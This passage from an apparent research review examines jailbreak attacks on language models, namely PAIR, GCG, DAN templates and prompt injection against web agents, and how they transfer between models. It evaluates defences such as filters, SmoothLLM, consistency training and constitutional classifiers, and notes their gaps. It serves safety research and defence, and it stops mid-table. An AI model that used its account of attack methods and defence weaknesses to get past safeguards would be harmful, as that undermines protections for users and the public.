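The harm scores suggest that PAIR's prompts did not transfer far better here than in the study by Chao and colleagues, despite the much higher success rates in the table. Even if every refusal scored the minimum of 1, the remaining replies averaged only about 1.9 on Llama-2-13B and about 2.4 on GPT-4. Most of the replies counted as successes evidently neither refused nor helped much. The researchers had also left out PAIR's judge model, so nothing filtered out prompts that had drifted from the original request. They treat transfer with a single query as a separate, stricter test, which implies that the rates in the table allowed more than one.

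The GCG results suggest that similarity between models does not alone determine whether a prompt transfers. Two sizes of Llama-2 from the same developer should be similar, but suffixes from the smaller one worked on 1.4% of requests on the larger one and on 96.1% on Mistral. The most likely explanation is that Mistral was easy to break and Llama-2 was not. Many of the suffixes may never have worked on the source model either, since GCG broke only 2% of requests when Chao and colleagues used it directly on Llama-2-7B. A weak prompt will fail on a well-defended model similar to its source, but may still succeed on an unrelated model with poor defences.

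The two accounts are partly compatible. If two models represent text in similar ways, the words an attacker adds should affect both similarly, and the disguise should work on both. One request on two Llama models is too little evidence to test this link. Researchers would have to measure the loss of influence across many pairs of models and check whether it predicts which prompts fail.

### Do prompts from robust models carry over better?

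Of the prompts that broke GPT-4, 71% also broke Vicuna, but only 27% of the prompts that broke Vicuna also broke GPT-4. It seems natural that a prompt that breaks a well-defended model should also work on a weaker one.

The clearest demonstration comes from prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for somebody else. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) had six models carry out everyday tasks on copies of websites such as Gmail and Amazon, with persuasive text planted on the page. An attack succeeded if the model clicked the planted button or link. They tested every model on the same 630 cases, which combined 18 tasks with 35 texts.

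Attacks redirected GPT-5 in 13% of cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-R1 in 43%, the highest. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, including 90% on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 88.8% on DeepSeek-R1. Attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 worked on the others only 39.1% of the time. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop attacks on the most robust model and expect them to work on weaker ones.

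Much of this asymmetry is arithmetic. When all models face the same cases, the transfer rates between models $A$ and $B$ are

$$T(A \to B) = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_A|}, \qquad T(B \to A) = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_B|},$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the sets of cases that succeeded on each. The numerator is the same in both directions, so the rate is always higher from the model with fewer successes. GPT-5 had about 80 successes and DeepSeek-R1 about 271. An 88.8% rate from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 means that 71 cases worked on both, and those 71 cases are only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. The rate in that direction could never have exceeded 30%, because GPT-5 had only 80 successes to match.

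The same limit applies to DeepSeek-R1, whose average transfer rate would have been about 50% even if every case that worked on another model had also worked on it. The reported 39.1% is most of that maximum, so it doesn't mean that the attacks that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1 worked only on that model.

The successes overlapped more than the arithmetic explains. If the models' weaknesses had been unrelated, the attacks that broke GPT-5 would have worked on the other models at their ordinary rates, about 27% on average, instead of 82.5%. This supports the idea that some prompts are strong in general, and that robust models are vulnerable mainly to those. But a low attack success rate isn't always a sign of robustness. Llama 4 Maverick clicked in only 17% of cases, but it also completed only 22% of its tasks without an attack.

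PAIR's figures are harder to interpret because each source model had its own set of prompts. The best comparison tests prompts from two sources on a third model. On Gemini, 44% of the prompts developed against GPT-4 worked, compared with 25% of those developed against Vicuna. On GPT-3.5, the rates were 65% and 52%. Prompts from GPT-4, the more robust source, worked more often on both targets. The GPT-3.5 gap could easily be chance, while the Gemini gap is less likely to be.

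However, the two sets of prompts also cover different requests. GPT-4's 48 prompts cover only the requests on which PAIR could break GPT-4, and these are presumably easier on other models too. Vicuna's 88 include many harder ones. Comparing only the requests that both sets share would remove this bias, but the published percentages don't allow it.

For an attacker with a list of requests, the number that succeed matters more than the success rate per prompt. Prompts found on Vicuna succeeded for 46 requests on GPT-3.5, while those found on GPT-4 succeeded for 31. On Gemini, the totals were almost equal, at 22 and 21. Prompts found on GPT-4, the more robust model, were individually more likely to work, but there were barely half as many, and finding them took thousands of queries to a commercial service whose operator could have noticed.

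## Why does a fresh PAIR search succeed against some models and fail against others?

PAIR writes its prompts for each target, so a failed search can't be explained by prompts that suited a different model. Chao and colleagues ran a fresh search on each target with the same attacker model, requests, judge and budget, and found jailbreaks for 88 of 100 requests on Vicuna, four on Llama-2 and none on Claude 2. Some targets might be too capable for the attacker model to mislead, or their developers might have put more work into safety. The attacker model might also have refused to write some prompts that would have worked.

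### More than 600 pairs of models

The grid of success rates by attacker and target mentioned earlier comes from a study designed to measure the effect of capability. The study used 22 open models as attackers. Its 29 targets were those same models plus several closed ones from Google and OpenAI. For each attacker and target, the success rate is the share of the first 50 HarmBench requests for which at least one of about 25 attempts worked.

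| Attack | How it searches | Attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Five streams of five rounds | 25 |
| TAP | Seven opening prompts, then three rounds of six based on the best two | 25 |
| PAP | Separate persuasive rewordings, with no feedback | 25 |
| Crescendo | Three conversations of eight rounds, each moving gradually towards the request | 24 |

Crescendo is the only one of the four that keeps earlier turns in the target's context. If the target refuses, the program deletes that exchange from the conversation and tries a different next step.

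Every target ran at temperature 0 with the same cautious system prompt, written for Llama-2. The attacker model also scored the replies during the search, but HarmBench's classifier labeled every attempt afterwards, and only those labels determined which attempts counted as successes.

Models with safety training often refuse to write jailbreaks, so the researchers removed the attacker models' refusals before the experiment. Each attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law that they used to measure capability, changed by at most about four percentage points as a result. Scores on an instruction-following test fell further, by 18 points for the strongest attacker, Qwen-2.5-72B. This could have reduced some attackers' successes, because the study counted a badly formatted prompt as a failed attempt.

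More capable attackers succeeded more often, with average success rising roughly linearly with MMLU-Pro score (rank correlation above 0.84). GPT-3.5 did poorly as PAIR's attacker, but this is weak evidence that capability doesn't help, because GPT-3.5 still had its safety training.

Scores in the social sciences predicted an attacker's success better than scores in science and engineering. The researchers suggest that good attackers draw on psychological insight and persuasiveness. That is plausible, but a multiple-choice exam doesn't test persuasion, and models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others.

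To compare targets, the researchers took the highest success rate that any attacker reached on each one. This rate fell slowly as the target's MMLU-Pro score rose to 62%, the score of the strongest attacker, and quickly above that. A curve based on the target's score alone accounted for 83% of the variation in this rate (R² = 0.83), but only after the researchers left out four early Llama models that didn't fit.

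The choice of judge made little difference. When the researchers ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and changed only the model scoring the replies, the share of requests with at least one success in 25 attempts stayed nearly constant. A better judge only helped pick the best prompt afterwards. However, this version of PAIR always used all its attempts, so a false positive couldn't end a search early.

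The researchers also ran PAIR on 50 requests from ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests about catastrophic risks. Every attacker succeeded more often than on HarmBench, but success rose with capability in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.62 compared with 0.67 on HarmBench.

TAP did best overall, and PAIR also beat PAP and Crescendo, but PAP and Crescendo tended to do better against the more robust targets. A low success rate for PAIR can therefore partly reflect the method's limits, even with a good attacker model.

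### The capability gap

The study's main prediction uses the difference in capability between attacker and target. It puts both exam scores and success rates on a logit scale:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

On this scale 50% becomes 0, and a change from 90% to 95% counts for more than a change from 50% to 55%. If $a$ is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score and $t$ the target's, the capability gap $\delta$ and the predicted success rate are given by

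$$\delta = \mathrm{logit}(a) - \mathrm{logit}(t), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k\,\delta + b.$$

The researchers estimated $k$ and $b$ separately for each target. The slope $k$ measures how much a better attacker helps, and the intercept $b$ gives the success rate when attacker and target have the same score.

For example, Mixtral, the model that Chao and colleagues used as PAIR's attacker, scored 40% with its refusals removed. Vicuna-7B scored 22%, so the gap is

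$$\delta = \ln\frac{0.40}{0.60} - \ln\frac{0.22}{0.78} = -0.41 + 1.27 = 0.86.$$

Vicuna-7B's coefficients are $k = 1.42$ and $b = 0.16$, which gives

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = 1.42 \times 0.86 + 0.16 = 1.38, \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.38}} \approx 80\%.$$

The same calculation gives very different results for other targets, still with Mixtral as the attacker. These are predictions for the best attack tried on each attacker and target, so they aren't PAIR's own success rates.

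| Target | MMLU-Pro score | $k$ | $b$ | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 22% | 1.42 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21% | 1.18 | −4.15 | 4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 33% | 0.97 | −2.94 | 7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40% | 1.23 | −1.78 | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60% | 1.54 | 1.23 | 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 16% | 1.06 | 1.31 | 93% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 63% | 2.05 | 2.83 | 71% |

Comparing the two Qwen models gives a rough estimate of the effect of capability alone, because they come from the same company and generation and probably had similar safety training. The larger model scored almost four times as high on the exam, but the predicted success rate against it is only somewhat lower, at 71% compared with 93% for the smaller model. The difference would be larger with a weaker attacker.

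In the formula, the success rate depends only on the gap between attacker and target, so it stays the same if both improve at the same pace on the logit scale. An old target becomes easier to break whenever someone releases a stronger open model that can serve as an attacker. The researchers recommend retesting deployed systems when that happens.

The researchers also used a median line to forecast how well people will do against future models, treating a human attacker as one that scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. In the formula above, the coefficients given for this line, $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$, imply a 31% success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. The study's separate fits for each target don't agree with that figure. Coefficients were published for 27 of the 29 targets, and without the four outliers, the medians for the remaining 23 are $k = 1.45$ and $b = 1.23$, which imply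 77%.

The most likely explanation is that −0.79 is the gap at which success reaches 50%, rather than the intercept. The median line would then imply 80% success between equally capable models, close to the separate fits. In the forecast for a future model scoring 95%, a human attacker would succeed on 11% of requests if −0.79 is the intercept and 51% if it is the gap for 50% success. Success falls as targets improve in both cases, but only the intercept reading would make human testers nearly useless that soon.

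### The models that don't fit

The four outliers are the three Llama-2 models and Llama-3-8B. Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B were built from the same pretrained model and have almost the same exam score, but the predicted success rate is 4% on Llama-2-7B and 80% on Vicuna-7B. Since the two models are about equally capable, the difference must come from what their developers did after pretraining.

The Llama family also shows that a more capable model can be easier to break. Llama-3.3-70B scored almost twice as high as Llama-2-70B, yet Mixtral's predicted success rate is 50% against Llama-3.3-70B and 7% against Llama-2-70B. The researchers note that Llama-2 models refuse even some harmless requests, and that Llama-3-8B appears to have been trained on attack prompts (adversarial training). Most later Llama models returned to the general trend.

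The formula describes the outliers poorly even when its coefficients are fitted to each one separately. For Llama-2-7B, nearly half of the observed success rates fell outside a range meant to contain 95% of them, so the 4% is only approximate. Taken literally, the fit implies that an attacker would need an MMLU-Pro score of about 90% to break Llama-2-7B on half the requests, which is far higher than any attacker in the study scored. The same success rate against Vicuna-7B would require a score of only 20%.

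The R² of 0.83 describes only the models that remained after the researchers removed those with the most unusual safety training, so it doesn't mean that capability explains 83% of the differences between models in general. Even among the remaining models, the more capable ones are often newer, and their developers may have had more time and reason to work on safety. The study couldn't separate the effect of capability from that of safety training, because giving every model the same safety training would have cost too much.

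The steep fall at the top of the range is also less certain than it looks, because it depends heavily on the closed models, which the researchers tested less thoroughly. They didn't run PAP or Crescendo on these models, and they ran TAP with only the strongest attackers. They took the closed models' exam scores from a public leaderboard and the developers' own documents, but tested the open models on their own, without letting them reason first. If the closed models were allowed to reason, their scores would overstate the gap.

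Still, the curve fitted to the Qwen models predicted success on the closed targets fairly well. When the gap was below −3.5 (for example, an attacker scoring 21% against a target scoring 90%), no attack succeeded on more than 20% of requests. This is good evidence that a much weaker attacker usually fails, whatever the exact shape of the curve.

### The UK AI Security Institute's finding

By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found only a weak relationship between capability and resistance to attack. The Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared models' resistance with their scores on GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions. The scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies (2025) presented the same comparison in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk based on the Institute's work. Davies acknowledged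 that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but attributed the large improvements to companies' effort and investment.

The data come from a public competition in March and April 2025, which the Institute sponsored and the security company Gray Swan AI hosted. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules while acting as agents, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that weren't in the competition.

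That last step means the comparison with capability is based on static attacks, often written for a different model, whereas PAIR's whole purpose is to write new prompts. The two studies also differ in most other respects:

| | Capability-gap study | Competition data |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Open models without refusals | People competing for prizes |
| Prompts | Written for each target | Selected from earlier successes and sent to every target |
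| Target's task | Answering harmful requests under one system prompt | Acting as an agent with simulated tools and its own rules |
| Success rate | The best that any attacker achieved | Average over the selected attacks |
| Capability exam | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |

Many of the competition attacks were also hidden prompt injections, like those Korgul and colleagues tested. In the competition, hidden injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. An agent that follows planted instructions has a different weakness from a chatbot that answers a disguised question, and greater capability might not help equally with both.

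The competition also covered a narrower range of models. It used leading models, while the capability-gap study included models as small as half a billion parameters. A trend that is obvious across the wider range can be hard to see among models that are all fairly capable.

An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. If the comparison covers the 19 models tested with the selected attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.17 to 0.67, so the data are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* acknowledges a "non-negligible" correlation between capability and resistance, but treats individual models as better evidence against a consistent link. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini are about equally capable, but attacks succeeded against them at substantially different rates.

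### Evidence about safety effort

The Institute's own experts ran separate tests, which are better evidence than the competition of how much effort a jailbreak takes. They looked for universal jailbreaks in leading systems with the companies' safeguards in place. Finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. An attack that was already public worked on the first system, but the experts had to invent one for the second.

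That comparison alone can't rule out capability as the explanation, because the later system may also have been more capable. Davies described a stronger test, in which his team attacked a single model on different subjects. Finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model's general capability was the same in both cases, so Davies attributed the difference to the company's work against biological misuse.

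Davies acknowledged that these times are a rough measure, and they don't show how PAIR would have performed. The protection also included layers outside the model, such as separate classifiers, so better refusal training wasn't the only cause.

Franco's PAIR results show a similar contrast without those extra layers. Fable 5 resisted PAIR much better than Opus 4.8 did on cybersecurity requests, but no better on hate speech. A general gain in capability should have helped with both.

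### Why PAIR failed on Llama-2 and Claude

Capability doesn't explain PAIR's failure on Llama-2. Mixtral scored almost twice as high as Llama-2-7B on MMLU-Pro, and the middle coefficients given above, which leave out the outliers, predict success on about 93% of requests. Chao and colleagues found jailbreaks for 4%, even though they allowed up to 90 queries instead of 25.

Llama-2's safety training is the best explanation for why it was harder to break than Vicuna, though one drawback of that training was that the model also refused harmless requests. The system prompt may have contributed, since Chao and colleagues used each model's default where one was available. But it can't be the main reason, because Vicuna was still much easier to break when the capability-gap study gave Llama-2's cautious prompt to every target.

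The evidence on Claude is less direct because the capability-gap study published no curve for it. PAIR found jailbreaks for 48% of requests on GPT-4 but only 3% on Claude 1, which was actually Claude Instant, a less capable model than GPT-4. If capability were the main factor, GPT-4 should have been harder to break. Anthropic's safety work is a more likely reason, and Claude v1.3's refusal of role-play templates is consistent with that explanation. With only query access, though, Chao and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the resistance came from the model's training and how much from any filter around it.

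The attacker's own refusals probably played only a small part. Mixtral wrote successful prompts for 88 of the same requests when the target was Vicuna, so it could clearly take part in the attack. It might still have avoided the more extreme prompts that a tougher target would require. But in the capability-gap study, the early Llama models remained very hard to break even for much more capable attackers that no longer refused.

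The capability gap between attacker and target may partly explain PAIR's low success rates on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco's attacker had no safety restrictions, but it was an open model and probably much less capable than either target. A stronger attacker might have found many more jailbreaks. Franco used only one attacker, so we can't tell from the results how much of the targets' resistance came from this gap.

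## Which defences stop these attacks, and what do they leave open?

The narrowest defence against DAN is to recognise the published templates and refuse any request that uses them. This doesn't stop new prompts, which are the only kind PAIR generates. Broader defences are designed to catch harmful requests in any wording, but they risk refusing more harmless ones.

### Blocking known templates

OpenAI seems to have blocked many jailbreak templates in GPT-3.5 in late 2023. Shen and colleagues put the same questions to three 2023 versions of the model. The rates below are shares of attempts, and "other templates" are the 129 outside the 11 largest groups.

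| Version | No template | Major templates, average | Major templates, best | Other templates, average | Other templates, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

By November, 39 of the 55 major templates succeeded less than 10% of the time. Requests without a template succeeded about 41% of the time throughout, so the change evidently targeted the templates and not the topics. Attackers were then more than four times as likely to succeed without a template as with one of those 39.

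The study's only evidence of how blocking affects harmless users is that the November version refused to calculate 1 + 1 inside a blocked template. There can't be many people who paste in a jailbreak template and then ask something innocent. Refusals of ordinary role-play are a bigger worry, since jailbreak prompts resemble the prompts people write for games. Shen and colleagues didn't test whether the November version refused more of these game prompts.

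The block was also incomplete. Three of the less common templates still succeeded more than 80% of the time, and rewording the blocked ones made them partly effective again. Chao and colleagues note that the popular templates are distinctive, often mentioning DAN or AIM by name, so a carefully designed filter could stop them. PAIR's prompts have no such distinctive marker, and PAIR found jailbreaks for 51 of 100 requests on the same November version.

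### Filters on the prompt and the reply

Shen and colleagues also tested three separate filters on GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation endpoint sorts replies into 11 categories of harmful content, such as violence and harassment. The OpenChatKit moderation model, from the company Together, checks both the question and the reply. Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails uses a language model to check whether the question breaks the rules before the target answers it. The table shows how many percentage points each filter cut from the success rate.

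| Filter | Plain questions (41.0%) | Average template (68.5%) | Best template (99.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 0.2 | 9.1 | 43.1 |
| OpenChatKit | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| NeMo-Guardrails | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

With the best filter, the average template still succeeded on 59% of attempts. Shen and colleagues suggest that their training data limited the filters. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 suggested ways to write racist content without writing any itself, which a filter for openly hateful text can miss.

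The 43-point drop for the best template is an apparent exception, probably caused by the tone the template imposed on the replies. The endpoint blocked far more of that template's answers about health (83 points) and law (71 points) than about malware or fraud (19 points each), even though legal advice isn't one of the harms named above. A template that produced politer answers might have avoided being blocked.

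The study reports no refusal rate for harmless questions. The filters stopped very few plain questions from the study's list, but many of those questions were mild, and the low numbers may only reflect how seldom the filters intervened.

### Rejecting improbable text

Another kind of filter ignores the meaning of a prompt and measures how predictable its wording is. A language model gives every token $x_i$ a probability based on the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a prompt with $n$ tokens is

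$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

If every token in a prompt has a probability of 1 in 20, the prompt's perplexity is 20. If an attacker adds a GCG suffix of the same length, with tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 5,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt rises to about 316, and a filter can reject it. PAIR adds a story or an explanation in fluent English. Its tokens are about as predictable as those in any other prompt, so the perplexity stays low however harmful the request is.

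Chao and colleagues tested two defences, a perplexity filter and SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt, randomly alters 10% of the characters in each, collects the target's replies and returns one that agrees with the majority. A GCG suffix depends on its exact tokens, so a few altered characters usually ruin it, but a model can still follow a story with typing errors. The table gives the share of 100 requests for which each attack jailbroke the target.

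| Attack and defence | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, no defence | 88% | 4% | 51% | 48% |
| PAIR, perplexity filter | 81% | 3% | 17% | 40% |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 39% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GCG, no defence | 56% | 2% | 57% | 4% |
| GCG, perplexity filter | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The perplexity filter and SmoothLLM both stopped nearly all of the GCG prompts. The perplexity filter hardly affected PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4, as expected, but SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success on both models. One reason may be that some of PAIR's prompts had only barely worked without the defence.

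The drop from 51% to 17% on GPT-3.5 is harder to explain. A perplexity filter uses only the text of the prompt, and there is no obvious reason why PAIR's prompts for GPT-3.5 should be much less fluent than its prompts for GPT-4. Some may have failed when they were sent again, regardless of the filter. This is only a guess, because the comparison doesn't include resending the prompts without a defence, but it makes SmoothLLM's result for GPT-3.5 somewhat less certain too.

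More importantly, Chao and colleagues tested the defences only by replaying prompts that PAIR had found on undefended models. In a real attack, PAIR would receive the replies that came through the defence and keep searching until a prompt worked. On Vicuna, 39 of the 88 replayed prompts (44%) survived SmoothLLM. If every prompt that works on undefended Vicuna independently had a 44% chance of surviving, an attacker who found three such prompts for a request would get at least one through 83% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower because requests differ in difficulty, but the 39% in the table still underestimates what an adaptive attacker could do.

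Chao and colleagues set the perplexity threshold at the highest value among their 100 plain requests, so the filter passes all of them. They don't report how often it would reject other legitimate text, such as computer code or a message full of spelling mistakes. SmoothLLM needs ten replies for every message, and it damages harmless prompts as much as harmful ones. The comparison doesn't include the effect on ordinary answers.

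### Training the model to see through the disguise

A developer can train the model to treat a disguised request like the plain one, rather than filter prompts. Consistency training does this with pairs of prompts: a harmful request $x$ that the model already refuses, and a jailbreak version of it, $\tilde{x}$. In the simpler version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first responds to $x$, and the developer then fine-tunes it to give the same refusal to $\tilde{x}$.

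Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that BCT teaches a model to memorise the examples. In their alternative, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the model answers $\tilde{x}$ in its own words throughout training. A frozen copy of the original model receives only the plain request $x$ and computes how probable each token of that answer would have been. Training then reduces the difference

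$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_t$ is a token of the answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_T$ is the frozen copy. If the model falls for the disguise and begins with "Sure", the frozen copy gives that word a tiny probability, because it would have refused. The difference is then large, and training makes "Sure" less likely.

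Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 HarmBench requests with PAIR-style jailbreak prompts, then tested them against fixed PAIR-style prompts for other requests and against an attacker similar to PAIR. The attacker, a 7-billion-parameter model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote a prompt, received the reply and a StrongREJECT score, and tried again for up to five rounds. It had eight such sessions per request, or up to 40 prompts, and needed only one success. The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of the attacker against each model on 15 requests, then ran the test on 83 others.

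The table gives the share of requests jailbroken in each test, then scores on three benchmarks of ordinary ability: graduate-level science questions (GPQA), mathematics problems (MATH-500) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

| Model and training | Fixed prompts | Trained attacker | Science | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 31.6% | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
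| Qwen3-4B, BCT | 0% | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, OPCT | 0% | 0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 37.8% | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, BCT | 4.1% | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, OPCT | 0% | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, original | 36.2% | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BCT | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, OPCT | 1.1% | 0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

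The two methods look almost equally good against the fixed prompts, and on the Qwen models they differ clearly only against the trained attacker. SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter were never tested against this kind of attacker. The exact BCT rates are a little uncertain, because the paper's text gives 12% and 4% for the two Qwen models instead of 16.9% and 12.0%.

OPCT's near-zero rates are impressive, but the test favoured the defence in several ways. The training prompts came partly from an untrained version of the same attacker with the same instructions, so the defended models had already been trained on prompts in its style. None of those prompts used ciphers or GCG suffixes. The attacker was also small, and more capable attackers generally do better. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which requires some successes, so if a defended model refused everything during the attacker's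 15 practice requests, the attacker got no reward and could not improve. A stronger attacker, or one first trained against an easier model, might have jailbroken the defended models.

Despite the paper's title, the loss of capability was not minimal on every model. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points in science and 22 in mathematics under OPCT. After BCT, gpt-oss-20b had a 0% jailbreak rate, but this is not a useful defence because the share of mathematics problems the model solved fell from 91% to 7%. Han and colleagues say that BCT made this model refuse far too much, but they don't separately report how often the models with jailbreak training refused harmless requests.

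Adding harmless examples probably reduces the damage. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained five models on about 100 PAIR-style pairs and 100 ordinary instructions. All five stayed within a few points of their original scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, even after BCT. MMLU is easier than GPQA, which may account for part of the difference.

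Their preferred method, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the model's internal state instead of its answers. A plain request and its disguised version usually end with different words, but the chat software adds the same tokens after both, typically about six, to mark the start of the reply. ACT trains the model so that its activations at these tokens for the disguised request match those for the plain one. In the experiments described earlier, Zhao and colleagues also found information about refusing just after the request.

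Shah and colleagues also used a trained attacker, which succeeded almost every time on the original models. ACT reduced its success rate to near zero on three of the five models, but BCT was much less reliable. In a further test, the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with compliant reasoning from its undefended version. ACT-trained models still tended to refuse, so the defence extended further into the reply than the shallow training Qi and colleagues described. But Shah and colleagues could undo much of ACT's effect by subtracting a single direction from the activations, which requires access to the model's weights.

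### Using transfer to catch jailbreaks

A guard, meaning a model used as a filter, is fast if it reads only the prompt, but a well-disguised prompt can fool it. A guard that also reads the reply has more evidence, but has to wait for the target to write it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise based on transfer. Very small models, with 125 million to 1 billion parameters, quickly write several draft replies. An existing guard then reads the prompt with the drafts and decides whether to pass the prompt to the target.

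The drafts can be useful even if they are poor answers. Small models often have weak safety training, so a prompt that can jailbreak a large model may well produce unsafe output from a small one, which is enough to alert the guard. A single draft can mislead, so the system checks several.

Cai and colleagues compared this with Llama Guard 2, a newer version of the classifier that judged PAIR's results. The drafts reduced missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4% compared with the same guard given only prompts, and by 17.38% compared with the guard given the target's own replies. When the target was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the system took 97% less time than a guard that waits for the reply.

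The results behind both averages vary widely between set-ups. The standard deviation of the second is 44.65%, so in some cases the drafts almost certainly missed more jailbreaks than the target's own replies did. The 32.4% also covers only GCG and AutoDAN, an automated attack that evolves variations of hand-written jailbreak prompts. Cai and colleagues included PAIR when they studied how well jailbreaks transfer to small models, but not in that average. The result is therefore more encouraging for defending against descendants of DAN than against PAIR.

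An attacker who knows about the drafts could look for prompts that small models can't follow. GPT-3.5 mostly gave unclear replies to encoded requests that GPT-4 understood. A model with a thousandth of the parameters would presumably do worse, so its drafts would be harmless nonsense.

The system classified 98% of harmless prompts correctly, the same as Llama Guard 2 on its own. Turning away the other 2%, or one in 50, would be a serious nuisance in a popular product.

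### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has reported a much lower refusal rate for a guard that covers fewer subjects. Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on synthetic examples based on a constitution, a written description of what the model may and may not discuss. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

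The previous version used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Attackers got past it by splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces, or by having the model answer in terms that made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. The new version judges the reply together with the prompt and checks it repeatedly while the model is writing. To save money, a cheap linear readout of the model's own activations screens everything, and only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a larger classifier, which is a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

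$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{readout}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those were presumably real attempts to get dangerous information, so the system would have refused at most one harmless query in 2,000. The paper compares the 0.05% rate with 0.38% in Anthropic's earlier work, but its own rebuilt copy of the older design flagged only 0.073%, so the improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. The system also uses about 97% less computation than the older design.

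To test the system, Anthropic paid people to look for a universal jailbreak that would make it answer eight dangerous questions. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. One attack, found after 30 hours, got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. None got answers to all eight. The older design had 13 such failures in 695,000 attempts, a rate that would give about four in 198,000. The lower count could be luck, since a count this low would occur around 12% of the time even if the new system were no better. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that both designs are hard to break than that the new one is harder.

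Cunningham and colleagues don't report a test of PAIR or DAN by name. A classifier that reads the reply should handle DAN well, since the template changes the model's character but usually leaves the dangerous content in plain words. It is less clear how well the classifier would stop PAIR, which could use its blocks as feedback. Expert testers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

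The classifier's narrow scope makes such a low refusal rate possible, but it also excludes most of PAIR's usual targets. A request for a phishing email or a hateful article isn't about weapons of mass destruction, so the classifier isn't designed to block it.

### What does it cost to break a deployed system?

Companies usually combine several of these defences, and outsiders can only test them together. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, did this for four systems in July 2026 and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It broke known jailbreaks into basic components, built a toolkit to recombine them automatically, and sent the systems several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and similar threats. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker using this toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that worked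 on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas.

| System | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
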